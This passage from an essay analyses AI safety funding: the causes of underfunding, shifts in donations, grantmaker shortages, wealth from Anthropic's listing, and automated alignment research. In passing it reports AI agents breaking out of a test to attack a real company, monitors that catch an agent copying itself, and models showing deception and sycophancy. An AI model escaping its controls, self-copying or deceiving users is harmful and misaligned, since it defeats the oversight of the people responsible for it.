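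Many experts also thought AGI was far away. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next year's survey, that date was 2047. Someone who expects a danger in forty years can reasonably delay most of the spending until researchers know what the systems look like.

Bostrom measured academic neglect of human extinction by searching the Scopus database of publications in August 2012. He found fewer papers on "human extinction" than on "dung beetle" or "Star Trek". Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* mocked his complaint, on the grounds that somebody will devote a career to any topic. A more serious objection is that his search missed most research on nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, which rarely uses that phrase. Bostrom acknowledges in a note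 that much has been written about individual risks. According to *Democratising Risk*, the study of existential risk is still relatively small but has grown considerably over the past ten years.

Stigma probably delayed safety research, but it cannot explain the ratio of safety to capability spending, because AGI projects were stigmatized too. Capability researchers could avoid the AGI label by building translation software or chatbots that customers would buy. Safety researchers had little to sell, so they depended on donors who did not mind seeming odd. There were a few such donors, and safety spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, when the subject was still unfashionable.

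### Psychology

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft of a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) asks why people do so little about the possible end of humanity. Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws mostly on experiments about everyday judgements.

One reason Yudkowsky gives is scope neglect, which means people respond too little to the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may have pictured one exhausted bird covered in oil and answered according to how that image made them feel. In another study Yudkowsky cites, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water raised the amount people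 would pay only about fourfold.

Economists have argued over such surveys for decades. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames insensitivity to scope on poor survey design. He notes that people would pay about 50% more to clean up the lakes in a whole Canadian province than in one small area, according to the graph behind a famous claim that they would pay only slightly more. He also lists more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people. Exxon had sponsored some of the research critical of these surveys, and William Desvousges, who led the bird study, had testified for oil and chemical companies. Such companies stood to gain if courts distrusted surveys that put a price on pollution.

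The dispute has since moved from whether people respond to size to whether they respond enough. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies that allowed anyone to judge this. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that Desvousges et al. had misread their study. A Norwegian survey about preventing oil spills of four sizes gave an ambiguous result. In the main analysis of *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) detected a difference only between a small spill and a very large one.

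Scope neglect would at most explain why a huge danger attracts no more money than a modest one. It better explains the behavior of ordinary voters and small donors than that of the foundations that supply most safety funding, whose staff compare projects by expected benefit per dollar. People may also disagree with philosophers like Bostrom about how bad extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that people want to prevent human extinction but do not generally consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.

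Yudkowsky's second reason is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and nobody can remember a human extinction. People on flood plains, for example, often refuse even heavily subsidised insurance and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen.

If availability matters, a vivid accident should increase funding. What happened in Britain in 2026 is consistent with this. Between the Hugging Face intrusion in July and the end of October, the British government promised a new unit to deal with AI systems that escape their controls and more money for its AI Security Institute. But the extinction warnings of September also came in that period, so the timing doesn't show whether the intrusion or the warnings prompted these promises.

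People also look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, 75% of people alone in a room reported smoke coming under a door, but only 10% did when two other people, working for the experimenters, ignored it. A foundation that sees no other foundation funding AI safety may likewise conclude that there is no emergency.

Yudkowsky warns against using claims of bias to win an argument. People can be biased about a danger that doesn't exist, so a psychological explanation for low spending is not evidence that spending is too low. The critics' factual claims need to be answered separately.

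### Politics

Spending on AI safety benefits many people a little. The House bill for CAISSI would cost each voter a few cents, which few would notice, and most voters care more about other issues. But a rule that delays a new model by several months could cost a single company a great deal, which gives it a strong reason to hire lobbyists.

The industry commonly argues that regulation would slow innovation or weaken American competitiveness. *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) criticises this claim for understating the danger. The Trump administration has largely sided with the industry on this. It rescinded President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI companies to report on safety, and in July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan entitled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) disputes that the United States is in a race with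 China worth running.

Such reversals are a problem in themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI safety needs commitments lasting years or decades, while governments change every few years. A researcher may not leave a secure job for a public institute that the next administration could rename or close.

Political obstacles explain weak regulation better than small research budgets. OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI, and a House committee approved the bill unanimously, so organised industry does not seem to be blocking the funds. Governments can also raise budgets quickly when ministers want to. Britain announced its £100 million AI taskforce less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, though the two-step American process is slower.

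### The case that safety is not underfunded

Some critics think the risk of an AI catastrophe is too speculative to deserve more money. They need not dismiss the risk altogether to defend this position. In Jones's baseline case, once its units are corrected, the optimal spending on a 1% risk of extinction is zero, because the model assumes that money reduces the risk only slowly. Bostrom himself warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify expensive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties.

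He answers the charge of speculation by saying that people normally take precautions after a disaster, which is impossible if nobody survives the first one. Taken alone, this argument would justify unlimited spending on any imaginable threat, so it needs some evidence that the threat is real. The Hugging Face intrusion provided a little evidence by showing that AI agents can break out of a test and attack a real company, which had been hypothetical for years, but it did not show how likely they are to kill everyone. The best argument for those who accept some risk but oppose more spending is therefore the lack of evidence that spending on safety works.

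Others think present harms are the underfunded problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lends them some support. Its example of a market failure is AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, which harms the victims but not the developer. Companies have even less reason to act on harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

This reasoning applies to catastrophes as well, so it supports spending more on both. To show that too much goes to catastrophic risk, critics would have to compare what an extra dollar achieves in each area, and nobody appears to have published even a total for work on present harms. Taking money from one area would not necessarily help the other. Coefficient would be more likely to move the money to its other causes, such as global health, than to audits of hiring software. Some work also helps with both, since a monitor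 that catches an AI agent copying itself can also catch one leaking medical records.

A third group trusts the market to supply safety. In a discussion of Armstrong's model, *AI arms race*, a commenter suggested that developers will have to make AI safe in at least some respects for it to be useful in the real world. Developers have probably funded a lot of work on reliability because they want to sell reliable products, and that incentive may be enough to address failures that are common, visible and mostly harmful to the buyer.

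Companies have much less incentive to prevent rare failures that harm other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents an expected $1 billion of damage, of which only $50 million would fall on the company through lawsuits and lost sales. The company would lose money by adopting it. If courts made the company liable for a fifth of the damage, its expected loss would be $200 million, and the safeguard would pay for itself. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to hear the case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance, partly because a shared insurer could pool the companies' money for safety research.

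Companies sometimes pay for more safety than customers demand. OpenAI, for example, said it would absorb the cost of its new monitoring system. Several other developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these measures work over the long term.

### What moved the money

The years since 2022 offer a rough test of whether safety funding follows public attention, experts' warnings or donors' wealth.

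| Period | Attention and warnings | Wealth | Safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 and 2023 | ChatGPT, the call for a pause and the extinction statement | FTX collapses | About $120 million from the main sources in 2023, and £100 million announced in Britain |
| 2024 and 2025 | No comparable surge | AI companies raise over $200 billion in 2025 | Coefficient's commitments rise from $168 million to $351 million |
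| January to August 2026 | The Hugging Face intrusion in July | Anthropic prepares to sell shares | Coefficient commits $352 million in August alone |
| September to November 2026 | Resignations and calls for a slowdown | Anthropic's offering raises over $81 billion | Britain promises its institute £120 million |

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI safety research lost a large donor just as public attention was rising. By then, the FTX Future Fund's reported grants and investments exceeded the estimate for all AI safety spending in 2023, though the fund also supported other causes and never paid some of its grants. Record public interest did not quickly replace the lost funding.

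Coefficient's commitments then doubled in 2025 without a new surge in attention. They were also growing rapidly before the resignations of September 2026, so those warnings cannot have caused most of that year's increase. The July intrusion may have contributed. In March, Berger still thought AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in late August he told Smith that AI progress over the last couple of years had made Coefficient's early bets look "quite prescient". Faster progress in AI may therefore have persuaded funders directly, rather than through news coverage.

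New wealth from Anthropic's share sale came too late to pay for Coefficient's summer grants, though donors may have given more freely because they expected it. Smith cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. But wealth alone is not enough, since by late September the OpenAI Foundation had paid out only a tiny fraction of its fortune. The growth so far has come mostly from rich people who took AI risk seriously before it was common to do so.

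Governments responded more to events. Britain's two largest announcements followed ChatGPT and the alarms of 2026, while the American testing centre's allocation stayed at about $10 million in both years when philanthropy grew rapidly.

Stigma is now a poor explanation for the gap, since mathematicians, heads of AI companies and ministers all discuss catastrophic risk openly. Scope neglect and similar habits of thought change too slowly to explain why funding grew at least tenfold in three years, though they may still keep AI low among voters' priorities. The public-good and competition explanations fit the evidence better. Both are consistent with safety spending growing while capability spending stays far ahead, and the three government testing bodies with known budgets still supply only 3% to 4% of the 2026 total. A shortage of researchers and grantmakers could also limit spending, even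 by donors who want to give more.

The next two years should provide a better test. If employees and early investors in AI companies sell their shares and safety funding jumps while news coverage fades, a lack of wealth was the main constraint. If they sell and the money goes elsewhere, doubts about the risk or the usefulness of the research will be a more likely explanation.

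## Whether more money can be spent well

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can use well in a given period. It depends on how many people can do the research, run organisations and choose which projects to fund. If AI safety is already near its limit, extra donations will mostly go unspent, raise salaries or pay for weaker work.

If each researcher costs $333,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the cautious estimate of $1.24 billion in grants for 2026 would pay for about 3,700 researchers for a year. The corrected count of safety staff worldwide is only about 1,480, and many of them work for companies or governments and do not need grants. Grantees must attract many new people, buy a lot more computing or spread the money over several years.

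### Money or grantmakers

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued that good AI safety projects lacked funds. More than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, and many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many think tanks outside the United States and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. An organisation in one of these areas could therefore lack a large donor even if it had able staff and a sound plan.

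By 2026, large funders reported a shortage of grantmakers, the people who find and investigate projects for donors. Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. In September, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its impact. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens of new grantmakers.

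The $30 million figure is plausible as an average. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full-time in early 2026, and dividing $1.24 billion among them gives $21 million to $41 million each. But an average does not show how much one more person would add, because colleagues might have made some of the same grants anyway.

Coefficient's own growth is better evidence that more money can be spent well. Its technical safety team roughly tripled in about a year, and its annual grants rose from $40 million to $140 million. Staff thought each dollar still did about as much good as before. If strong projects had been scarce, the additional grants would probably have done less good per dollar. However, the staff who made this judgement had also chosen the grants, and the number of researchers seeking money was growing at the same time.

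The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), challenged the claim in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million, including METR and the training programme MATS. He also asked why Coefficient could not do the same as SFF, which hires evaluators for a month or two and distributes millions of dollars.

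Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from someone other than Coefficient. Its next project might be useful but not as good as Coefficient's other options. Coefficient might have funded it recently and not had time to check whether it needed more, or might not yet have reached it in the queue. Only the last two reasons are signs of a grantmaker shortage. The first reflects a shortage of money from other donors, as Todd said, and the second reflects a shortage of good ideas.

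Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, reported two of these shortages. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the programme. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

### What rejection rates can show

Small open grant rounds reject most applicants. The platform grantmaking.ai made 33 grants from 581 applications in 2026 (5.7%). *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports a similar rate for a general programme, which funded 42 of 654 applications (6.4%). The British government's Alignment Project accepted about one in thirteen.

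These rates do not show whether the rejected projects were good. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the round had $1 million to give in amounts of $5,000 to $50,000. It could have funded at most 200 of the 581 projects at the minimum amount, or 20 at the maximum, however good they all were. If the organisers spent the whole budget, the 33 grants averaged about $30,000 and left no money for other projects.

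Reviewers' time was short too. Three people assessed the applications, about 190 each if split equally, and the organisers aimed to finish 15 days after the deadline for priority review. A rejection rate also combines rejections made for different reasons. The reasons the organisers of ACX Grants gave included too little money, conflicts of interest, projects that did not suit the programme and proposals they could not evaluate in enough depth.

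A funder could learn more by asking reviewers to sort rejected applications into those they would fund with more money, those they would need more time to judge, and those they would reject whatever the budget. SFF came close to this in 2025, when it reran its simulation with extra money and its evaluators still found uses for the additional funds.

### The wealth expected from AI shares

Large holdings of AI shares could soon make the shortage of grantmakers much worse. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimated in May that three groups held or intended to give away about $370 billion.

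| Source | Calculation | Philanthropic assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their 13% share in a company worth $900 billion | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate, raised for the higher share price | About $60 billion |

Ransohoff assumed that these donors would want to spend 10% of their assets a year, or $37 billion. She thought the annual total could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors raised the rate to 15%. Stan reported that Coefficient's Alexander Berger projected a similar amount, about $40 billion a year.

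Those figures cover all charitable causes. American charities already receive about $600 billion a year, so Ransohoff thought they could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. She was less sure that donors with this much new wealth would find $50 billion worth of projects they liked.

### One path through Chuzeville's model

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much of this wealth could reach AI safety in the narrow sense. His model reduces each pool of assets according to how much the owners can turn into cash or gifts (liquidity), how much they pay out each year, and what share they give to AI safety. It then compares the result with how much the field could use responsibly.

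The calculation for Anthropic's founders starts with $78.3 billion in pledged shares and ends with $3.68 billion a year for AI safety. The percentages below are illustrative, but they reproduce his result.

| Step | Illustrative share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledged wealth | – | $78.3 billion |
| Amount they can sell or donate | 50% | $39.2 billion |
| Amount they pay out in a year | 20% | $7.8 billion |
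| Amount that goes to AI safety | 47% | $3.68 billion |

Halving any one of these percentages would halve the final amount. The OpenAI Foundation's pool is almost three times as large, at $221.5 billion, but in the model it gives less to AI safety, $3.17 billion a year. That is 1.4% of its assets, compared with 4.7% for the founders. Together the two sources would supply $6.84 billion in 2028, up from $0.41 billion in 2027.

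Chuzeville estimates that the field could use only $0.92 billion of this $6.84 billion in 2028. The remaining $5.92 billion would have to be saved, spent on new capacity or sent elsewhere. The unused money would total about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The field could first use the full $6.84 billion in 2033.

This recovery depends on capacity growing by 49% a year, from $0.92 billion in 2028 to the $14.86 billion he projects for 2035. Technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year in McAleese's 2025 count. At that rate, with spending per person unchanged, the field could not use $6.84 billion a year until about 2039.

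Chuzeville's starting point looks too low, however. He puts the field's funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, although Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. His figure for 2028 is also below the cautious estimate of grants for 2026. Part of the difference comes from his stricter definition of AI safety, and some of the grants made in 2026 will pay for work in later years. He expects usable funding to grow 4.2-fold between 2025 and 2028. Applying that growth to the $566 million Manifund counted for 2025 gives about $2.4 billion, still only about a third of the money available in his model.

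The projected giving may also be too high. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation gives AI safety about three times as much each year as it had approved for all causes combined by early December 2026. The foundation has already put $50 million into each of two annual rounds for community nonprofits, and it announced the second in October. Chuzeville calls his work a scenario, not a forecast, and the choice of cause is its least certain step because most of the donors have not yet chosen one.

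### Since Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. At $87.64, they would be worth about $144 billion. The estimate excludes the founders' personal pledges.

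About half of it is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic created the fund in October and gave it 5% of the company's shares, which were worth $74 billion on 23 November. It has not announced when the fund will begin to distribute money. The rest consists of shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts, which are up to three shares for each one from longer-serving staff.

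The founders' pledges also grew in value. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them using the last private share price in October and got a figure close to Chuzeville's $78.3 billion. At the listing price, they were worth $112 billion. If the founders gave 4.7% a year to AI safety, as in Chuzeville's model, their contribution would rise from $3.68 billion to about $5.3 billion. But Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

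Very little of this wealth can be sold or given away yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The founders may have to keep most of theirs until November 2027, which fits the 2028 jump in Chuzeville's model.

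Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let them choose recipients later. Ransohoff notes that these accounts pay out 20% to 25% a year on average, more than foundations do. But they have no minimum annual payout, so a donor who cannot find a convincing project can leave the money there indefinitely.

Anthropic's separately announced gifts offer a little evidence about its priorities. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of these is mainly for preventing an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company chose these gifts, and its founders and employees may prefer other causes.

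### If AI shares fall

If Anthropic's shares fell 80% from their price on 23 November, they would be worth about $17.50 each. The $144 billion in charitable commitments would shrink to $29 billion, and the founders' pledges to about $24 billion. A commenter on Chen's questions for grantmakers reported an estimate from Claude of a 10% chance of such a fall at leading AI companies within two years, but would have guessed higher.

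In Chuzeville's model, an 80% fall in the value of both companies would cut the money available in 2028 from $6.84 billion to about $1.4 billion. That is still more than the $0.92 billion he thinks the field could use that year. If he is right about capacity, a crash would at first mostly remove money the field could not yet use, and would affect research only later. This assumes the founders would keep their revocable pledges after losing most of their wealth.

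A crash could hurt existing funders sooner. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025. They will not profit personally, but a crash would reduce what those shares could pay for.

An organisation that expands before the money arrives takes the greatest risk. Suppose a group with a $10 million budget hires staff to spend $40 million a year because it expects gifts of AI shares. If those gifts are worth 80% less than expected, it will receive $6 million of the extra $30 million and have to lay off most of the new staff, much as some grantees of the FTX Future Fund did. Cash that a funder has already paid doesn't carry this risk. Coefficient Giving argues for giving more now because organisations need time to hire and plan before a larger wave of donations.

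### Larger grants and Project Tailwind

Funders can move more money with the same staff by making larger grants. A $20 million grant may take longer to investigate than a $1 million grant, but probably not twenty times as long. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. But a mistake on a larger grant wastes more money, and the recipient still has to find staff.

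New organisations could add capacity in areas where existing ones cannot grow. Coefficient thinks many of the founders it seeks through Project Tailwind currently work at leading AI companies. In some of its other searches, staff identify a gap that nobody is filling, then recruit a founder and help them start an organisation.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* explains why grantmakers could start more projects by matching ideas with people than by waiting for proposals. An open call requires each applicant to have both a good idea and the ability to carry it out. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people have a good idea, 100 could run a project, and the two traits are unrelated. Only about ten people will have both. A grantmaker who matched the ideas with people able to run them could in principle start up to 100 projects.

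The matching takes much more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, and those staff are already scarce. Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. Muehlhauser acknowledges that founders are scarce too, but says grantmakers can find more of them by searching for longer. Recruiting from AI companies has another drawback, because a safety researcher who leaves to start a nonprofit no longer works on the company's own models. It is too early to judge Project Tailwind by the organisations it creates.

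### Pay and computing

Competing with AI companies for staff is expensive. Senior AI researchers at leading companies often earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. Hiring 200 of them at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about a sixth of the cautious estimate of grants for 2026.

Higher pay adds to safety research only if it attracts people who would otherwise do something else. If nonprofits hire from one another, or from companies' safety teams, the same people do similar work for more money. Giving 1,000 existing researchers a raise of $200,000 each would cost $200 million and might not add any new ones, though it could still help by persuading some of them not to leave for capability work.

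Safety researchers could spend more money on computing without hiring anyone. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $1.40 on R&D computing for each dollar it spent on staff and other non-computing costs. If safety nonprofits with $300 million in non-computing costs matched that ratio, they would spend about $420 million a year on computing. Researchers could then test methods on larger models and repeat experiments they can now afford to run only once.

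How much funding for compute achieves depends on what researchers lack. A group with promising experiments waiting would benefit at once, but a group short of ideas would mostly just spend more. Small grants of compute credits, such as the $50,000 that Thinking Machines Lab offers, can show which groups have experiments waiting. A funder could start with these grants and give much more to the groups that use them well.

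### Mass campaigns

Media and political campaigns can spend billions of dollars because the firms that make films, place advertisements and run election campaigns already exist. A major Hollywood film can cost $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion.

Safety advocates who favour such campaigns point out that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm spent $310,000. Good Ventures cannot make up the difference, because US law bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and tightly restricts their support for lobbying. This work may be limited more by a lack of money from individual donors than by a lack of people to spend it.

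But a large budget does not guarantee an audience. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI, had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews but earned only about $713,000 at the American box office, or roughly 64,000 tickets. A heavily funded campaign would also give critics more reason to say that donors manufacture public fear. Even if a campaign for regulation succeeded, researchers would still have to solve the technical problem of making advanced AI safe.

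### AI agents as researchers

If AI agents can do safety research, computing can make up for some of the field's shortage of people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic. AI agents found ways to reduce all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

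All ten failures were easy to measure, so an agent could try many methods and keep the ones that improved the score. Money can pay fairly directly for more of this kind of work, through more agents and more attempts. Progress is harder to buy on problems that lack a reliable score, such as telling whether a very capable model is hiding its aims. The methods may also work less well on models much larger than those in the study.

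Choosing which research to do is harder for AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least that high (55 of 92 pairs) about 4% of the time, so even the best model's score is weak evidence of skill, especially since several models took the test. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

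Grantmakers therefore cannot yet delegate their main task to these models. Agents may even add to the shortage, because they make proposals and early results easier to produce, and someone still has to decide which ones deserve a larger budget. If agents had helped applicants send grantmaking.ai ten times as many proposals, each of its three reviewers would have had more than 1,900 to read.
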